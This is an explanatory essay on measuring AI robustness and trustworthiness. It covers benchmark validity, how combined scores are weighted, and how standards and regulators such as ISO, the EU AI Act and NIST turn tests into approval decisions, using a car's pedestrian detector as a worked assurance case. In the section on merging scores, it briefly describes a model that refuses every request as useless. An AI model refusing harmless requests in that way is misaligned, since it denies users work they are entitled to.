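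| Discriminant validity | Does it also capture something else? | Accuracy in fog mostly reflects general competence |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict what it should? | Cars with higher scores fail just as often on the road |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what people already know? | A detector that ignores its input gets full marks |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Developers train for the score and accuracy falls |

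A test should also give similar results when repeated. Measurement researchers call this reliability, but it is a property of the test, not the system. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can produce the same score every time while leaving out much of what it is meant to measure. Agreement between different measures doesn't prove that they are right either, because they can share a mistake. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) makes this point about methods for explaining a model's decisions, which may all give the same wrong explanation.

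AI benchmarks often lack evidence of validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks. About 78 per cent of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53 per cent offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

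In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked convergent and discriminant validity by running 53 language models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks with unusable results and compared how the other 48 ranked the models. Correlations between rankings from safety benchmarks with the same label, such as "bias" or "refusal", were often near or below zero. A shared scoring format, such as multiple choice, predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

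When scored by accuracy, the social bias benchmark BBQ ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. In one question, Maria and John go to the gym together and the model has to choose who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

Desai and colleagues didn't study robustness, so their result is only a warning for robustness scores. They add that a weak correlation doesn't always mean a bad test. The Apgar score for newborn babies combines five signs, including heart rate and breathing, which need not move together. These signs make up the construct, whereas thermometers in one room all measure the same temperature and should agree. Trustworthiness seems more like the Apgar score, since there is no reason to expect privacy and fog resistance to go together. But anyone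 who builds such a score then has to justify which parts it includes and how much each one counts.

### Merging and weighting

Suppose two agents have these scores:

| | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Equal weights | Robustness counts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.850 | 0.863 |
| System B | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.857 | 0.848 |

B has the higher combined score if all three properties count equally, but A does if robustness counts for half and the others for a quarter each. If the other two properties split the remaining weight equally, the lead changes when robustness counts for about 38 per cent, only slightly more than a third. Further testing of A and B cannot show which weights are right, because any choice of weights, including equal ones, is a value judgement about how much each property matters to the buyer.

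The scores may also be in different units, such as a ratio of accuracies for robustness and a Brier score for predictability. An agent that always reported 50 per cent confidence would get a Brier score of 0.75, so A's 0.70 would be worse than no information. In a plain average, A's consistency can make up for this. Setting a minimum for each property prevents that, but choosing the minimums is also a value judgement. A minimum predictability of 0.75 would exclude A, and a minimum robustness of 0.85 would exclude B.

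Averages hide even more when improving one component tends to worsen another. Desai and colleagues found that models better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse at answering harmless ones. A model that refuses everything would score 1 on the first property and 0 on the second, and a model that refuses nothing would score the reverse. Both would average 0.5, though the first is useless and the second may be dangerous. In the medical tests described earlier, Gu and colleagues averaged five stress tests, covering missing images, altered formats and substituted images, into one robustness score. A hospital that saw only the average couldn't tell which of these a model handled badly.

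A merged score depends on the rule for combining scores as well as on the weights. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) finds that with a plain average, manipulating a small fraction of the tests may be enough to change which model ranks first. Publishers of a merged score can at least show how much the result depends on their choices. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which rates benchmarks themselves, recalculates its ratings with equal weights, with noise added to the scores and with some models removed. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each component separately, but accept that a combined measure can help when no single measure is adequate.

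### What kind of number it is

Two scores can both be 0.9 and support quite different conclusions.

| Kind of number | Example | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | A comes above B | Choosing between them for the purpose ranked | Deciding whether either is good enough |
| Ratio | The detector keeps 0.9 of its clear-weather accuracy in fog | Calculating accuracy in fog from accuracy in clear weather | Comparing detectors whose clear-weather accuracy is unknown |
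| Probability with stated conditions | It fails in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters in a family car's usual conditions | Estimating harm and checking a legal or engineering limit | Predicting failures under other conditions |
| Index | Its merged score is 0.9 | Screening products, or following one product over time by a fixed formula | Estimating how often it will fail |

If a fleet of family cars has 50,000 such encounters a year, the probability in the table implies an average of at most about 50 failures a year. An index of 0.9 doesn't give an expected number of failures. Halving the failure rate means half as many failures on average over the same number of encounters, but an index of 0.8 doesn't mean twice the trustworthiness of 0.4.

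Awadid and Robert propose a better candidate for a single score, the probability that a system has all the properties required of it. The required properties could be the buyer's own minimums, so that a strong result on one property couldn't offset a weak result on another, as it can in an average. If an assessor is 95 per cent sure that a detector meets each of three minimums, the probability that it meets all three is at least 85 per cent. This number has a clear meaning, but only for someone who accepts those minimums and the assessor's evidence. It also doesn't show how far below a minimum the detector might fall.

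### The same system in another role

Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 100 and rarely reports one who isn't there. A town could rely on it to count people at a crossing, because planners can correct for a 1 per cent undercount. It could also be a useful backup for a driver who fails to react to one pedestrian in 1,000, even though the two wouldn't fail independently. The same detector would be lethal as the only thing controlling the brakes of a driverless car.

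Whether a model is trustworthy also depends on who uses it. In an example from Petrolo and colleagues, a classifier with a good record labels a photograph of a Siberian husky as a wolf. An ordinary user accepts the label, but a dog trainer who knows the same test results rejects it. The trainer can keep using the classifier because its occasional mistakes are easy for a trainer to spot. Similarly, a radiologist may be able to rely on a model that sometimes marks a harmless shadow as a tumour, because they can look at the scan and overrule the model. A patient who uploads the same scan at home usually can't do this, and needs either a model that makes fewer mistakes or a doctor to check its answer.

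## How standards and regulators turn measurements into decisions

Someone has to decide whether a detector may be sold for a particular role. Standards bodies and regulators mostly prescribe a procedure that sets out what the manufacturer must write down, test and justify before that decision. Few of their documents set a numerical threshold that the system must meet.

### The ISO/IEC 24029 procedure

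The ISO/IEC 24029 series has three parts. Part 1 (ISO, 2021) surveys existing ways of assessing neural networks. Part 2 (ISO, 2023) covers formal methods, which prove properties of the networks. Part 3 covers statistical methods and was a draft in December 2025. Voting on the draft had closed by 28 April 2026, according to its ISO stage code, but it had not yet been published as a standard.

For the pedestrian detector, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

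1. **State the domain.** The manufacturer lists the attributes of the intended conditions and their limits, such as a top speed of 80 km/h.
2. **List the perturbations.** Engineers can work down from the domain by dividing it into weather, lighting and road surface. They can also work up from field failures, which may reveal a problem nobody had listed, such as smears left by a worn wiper.
3. **Specify the expected response.** The detector might have to keep its box around a person, or keep its confidence within a stated range.
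4. **Choose a method.** Formal methods need an exact specification of the expected response. Some statistical methods can do without one, because the labelled test data show what the right answers are.
5. **Set a threshold and justify it** before the test.
6. **Test** each part of the domain against its own threshold, using data as independent of the training data as is practical.
7. **Monitor.** The manufacturer regularly collects data from actual use and checks them against the same thresholds, more often if the risk is higher.

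The expected response can also concern a sequence of decisions, a case the ISO draft calls reachability. For the car, this could mean checking whether a series of braking decisions can end in a collision. The draft warns that sampling can miss some of the sequences that end in one, and recommends sampling only when the network has few possible outputs.

The system doesn't have to cope with every perturbation itself. For example, it can detect fog and hand control to the driver, in which case the testers measure how well it detects fog. That seems sensible if someone also checks whether drivers take over in time.

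### Thresholds without values

The ISO draft requires a threshold for each of its main methods. Depending on the method, this is the largest acceptable drop in performance, the largest acceptable share of failed test cases or a critical probability of failure. The draft gives no values and leaves the organisation to choose them.

Under the draft, one manufacturer can limit the performance drop in fog to 2 points and another can allow 20. A single limit for all systems would make little sense, because missing a pedestrian is more serious than missing a word in dictation. But a manufacturer that sets no threshold at the start may set one during development, after measuring baseline performance. If an early version loses 15 points in fog, the manufacturer could then choose a limit of 20 and pass.

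It is better to derive the threshold from the harm. Suppose the car may fail to stop in at most 1 encounter in 1,000, 1 encounter in 100 happens in fog, and the manufacturer allots half the permitted failures to fog. The braking system may then fail in at most 5 per cent of foggy encounters (0.0005 divided by 0.01). This limit applies to encounters, so the manufacturer still has to work out what it implies for single images.

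The draft recommends using two methods only to compare models, not to judge a single model. One, like the CLEVER score, estimates the distance to the nearest error from the network's gradients. The other measures how sharply the network bends the surface on which its outputs lie, on the theory that a simpler surface means a more robust network. Neither method's result can be converted into an acceptable failure rate.

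The procedure continues after sale. If a network keeps learning in service, the organisation has to test each update on both the old and the new data, which would show whether it has got worse at something it used to do well. The draft also recommends a final assessment at retirement, to help the designers of the replacement.

### Road vehicles

ISO 26262, the basic safety standard for car electronics, deals with malfunctions. As Salako and Muhammad summarise it, engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often the situation arises and how well people can control it, and this rating determines how rigorous the development has to be. But a detector may miss somebody in a dark coat even though none of its parts is faulty, and a standard for malfunctions does not address that kind of failure.

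ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that come from the limits of a function working as designed. Manufacturers have to look for triggering conditions, such as low sun on a wet road, evaluate how the system responds to them, and search for hazardous scenarios that nobody has yet identified. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to AI components and gives guidance on arguing that they are safe.

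UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case (an assurance case about safety) and lists topics the case must address, but it sets no pass mark for road performance. The manufacturer must choose and track indicators that would show, once the vehicles are in service, if a claim in the case is false.

UN Regulation No. 152, which governs the approval of emergency braking systems in cars, sets numerical requirements in a passage headed "robustness". Testers run each scenario twice and may repeat it once if a run fails. No more than 10 per cent of all pedestrian runs may fail. This is a useful check that the system works on a test track, but it is very weak evidence of a low failure rate. Even 20 runs without a failure are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 14 per cent.

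### Aviation and medicine

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its machine learning guidance in March 2024, covering systems that assist a human or work alongside one. Under this guidance, applicants should verify that the trained model is stable across its whole operational domain and robust in adverse conditions. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on turning this kind of guidance into formal specifications. The industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been drafting a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324. Aviation already has failure-rate targets for the aircraft and its systems, so a robustness result has to be part of an argument about whether those targets are met.

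In medicine, guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) completed in December 2024 allows a manufacturer to submit a plan describing future changes to a model, how it will test each change and what results would be acceptable. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA also asks for performance results for separate groups of patients, which makes it harder to hide a bad result in an average.

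These regimes differ most in who judges the evidence. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, whereas in Europe an authority must approve a new vehicle type before it is sold. Aviation authorities and the FDA also review the applicant's evidence in advance. In all of these regimes the manufacturer does most of the testing, so a reviewer needs enough expertise to notice when the tests omit a relevant condition or use a threshold chosen to suit the product.

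### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example by having a backup, and must resist attacks, including poisoned training data and adversarial examples. The manufacturer must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't require the same for robustness. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance, but the Act, like the ISO draft, gives no values for them.

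The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is itself such a product, and the law on that product requires an outside assessment. A component can qualify because of the harm its failure could cause. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the example of software that tunes a household gas appliance to burn efficiently. A failure could produce carbon monoxide, so the software can qualify even though its maker may describe it as a way to save fuel.

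Article 15 still won't apply directly to the pedestrian detector. Cars and aircraft are on a list of products, known as Section B, to which most of the Act does not apply directly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved machinery to the same list. Corresponding requirements are to be added to the laws for these sectors later, and the Commission must do this for machinery by 2 August 2028. By contrast, a model that reads hospital scans must meet Article 15 itself if it qualifies as high-risk.

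The amendments also postponed the rules. Article 15 applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those controlling critical infrastructure. For AI in regulated products, including medical devices, it applies from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

A type and model already on the market by the relevant date can stay on sale under the old rules until its design changes significantly. Manufacturers therefore don't have to recertify old products, but the rule could discourage them from retraining a model with a known weakness, because a significant change would bring it under the full requirements.

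An AI system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement once the standard's reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines for these standards in April and August 2025. They published one, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. A manufacturer therefore has no harmonised standard for robustness and has to argue for itself that its system's level of robustness is appropriate. Following ISO/IEC 24029 may help with that argument but doesn't create the legal presumption.

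Whoever writes these standards will largely decide what "appropriate" means in practice. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about how they are written in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (27 November 2026).

### NIST's evaluation framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has taken a more flexible approach. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) introduces a draft framework that helps an organisation design its own assessment for anything from a statistical model to an AI agent. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft was open for comment until 6 October.

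Pan and colleagues describe a four-stage process in which the organisation sets out its objectives, constructs an evaluation suited to the context, applies the measurements and then questions the resulting evidence. The tests consist of "events" and "tools", which produce data on "blocks" related to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For a pedestrian detector, an event could be a night of staged crossings in the rain, and a tool could be software that records when the brakes engage.

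Each organisation designs its own assessment, so two buyers could evaluate the same detector and get results that can't be compared. An article in Corporate Compliance Insights recommends asking what the evaluators wanted to learn, why they chose their measurements, what assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what they didn't test. The last question is probably the most useful for a safety-critical system, because a report of successful tests can easily leave out what wasn't tested.

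### An assurance case for the pedestrian detector

An assurance case sets out a main claim, the smaller claims that support it, and the evidence for each. Here the main claim is that the braking system is acceptable in a family car whose driver remains in charge. A short version could rest on four smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Why the case needs it |
|---|---|---|
| A. The car fails to stop for a person in its lane in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters | 4,603 staged encounters without a failure | It gives the failure rate, at 99 per cent confidence |
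| B. Differences between the test track and the road have little effect on that rate | Tests with haze, glare and ageing cameras, each against a limit set in advance | The staged encounters can't reproduce every small variation |
| C. The driver finds out if the camera stops working | Review and tests of conventional software that checks the images and gives a warning | The network can't detect anyone without usable images |
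| D. The manufacturer will notice if A, B or C stops being true | Logs from cars in use, and new tests after each update | Roads, cameras and software all change |

The robustness tests support only claim B, by giving some reason to think the rate measured on the track will hold on the road.

A defeater is a doubt that, if true, would make a claim false or leave it unsupported. Suppose a reviewer watches recordings of the staged encounters and notices that every dummy was standing up. If 1 encounter in 500 involves someone lying in the road, and the detector misses half of these people, those misses alone add up to 1 failure in 1,000 encounters. Claim A would then be false. The robustness tests don't resolve the doubt, because they also used only standing people.

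The manufacturer could narrow claim A to people who are standing, but the narrower claim would no longer support selling the car for ordinary roads. It could instead look for evidence that people hardly ever lie in the road, or it could test the detector. If it staged 12 encounters with dummies lying down and the car hit five, the test would confirm the doubt and the manufacturer would have to withdraw claim A.

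After retraining the detector, the manufacturer can't simply reuse the old results. It could stage two new sets of encounters:

- With dummies lying down, 44 encounters without a failure would show, at 99 per cent confidence, that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 10 of them. Such encounters would then add at most 1 failure in 5,000 encounters overall, a fifth of the permitted total.
- With dummies standing up, the failure rate has to fit within the other four fifths, or about 1 in 1,250. That takes about 5,750 encounters without a failure, compared with 4,603 before.

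Together the two results support claim A at 98 per cent confidence, because each test has a 1 per cent chance of passing a system that is exactly at its limit. If 98 per cent isn't enough, both sets have to be larger. The calculation also depends on the estimate that 1 encounter in 500 involves someone lying down, which needs its own evidence.

Nobody can list every way a person might look on a road, so some doubt remains. The manufacturer can record this doubt in the case and use claim D to watch for new problems, for example by saving the video whenever a driver brakes hard and the system does not. Salako and Muhammad describe a US field trial that recorded vehicle data ten times a second with matching video. Analysts later sorted the warnings into valid, false and missed. This takes a lot of work, but it catches missed warnings that an ordinary log leaves out.

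An assurance case can also go badly wrong if its writers assume that the system is safe. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. Many of those involved had already believed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the case as paperwork. Reviewers therefore need independence and enough time to look for doubts like the one about the dummies.

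### Whether to put a number on confidence

Researchers disagree about whether an assurance case should state how confident its readers ought to be, as a probability that the main claim is true. There is a good argument for doing so, because remaining doubt can matter more than the claimed failure rate. Suppose an assessor is 99 per cent sure that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters and knows nothing about the other 1 per cent of cases. In the worst case, the car always fails in those, so the chance of failure in the next encounter could be as high as

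0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.011,

or about 1 in 91. To keep this chance below 1 in 1,000, the assessor would have to be more than 99.9 per cent sure of the claim, and the claimed failure rate would have to be lower too. A regulator who sees only "fewer than 1 in 1,000" can't tell how much protection the claim offers.

Calculating the confidence for a whole case is difficult. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, of NASA, reviewed the proposed methods in 2017 and showed that they could give implausible results. The methods' supporters had mostly relied on examples where the answer looked reasonable, and had rarely tested whether the methods led to better decisions.

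Multiplying the probabilities of the claims in a safety case can give a result that depends on how finely the argument is divided. If a case has four independent claims, each 95 per cent certain, the probability that all four are true is 81 per cent. If a more careful writer divides the same argument and evidence into 20 claims, and assessors again give each one 95 per cent, the result is 36 per cent. In principle the assessors should give the smaller claims higher probabilities, but people are unlikely to distinguish 95 from 99 per cent consistently enough to do this.

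Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby argue in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) that no single measurement can express confidence in an assurance case. They first ask whether the argument would be logically sound if its evidence were accepted, and then whether its writers have looked hard for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) and recorded the doubts that remain. They also use probabilities for the strength of evidence and allow assessors to combine them through the argument, but only alongside these checks.

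This seems the most workable approach. The number of staged encounters gives a basis for putting a figure on claim A. Any probability given to the doubt about unlisted kinds of pedestrian would be mostly a guess, so a regulator would learn more from a plain description of what the manufacturer looked for and how.
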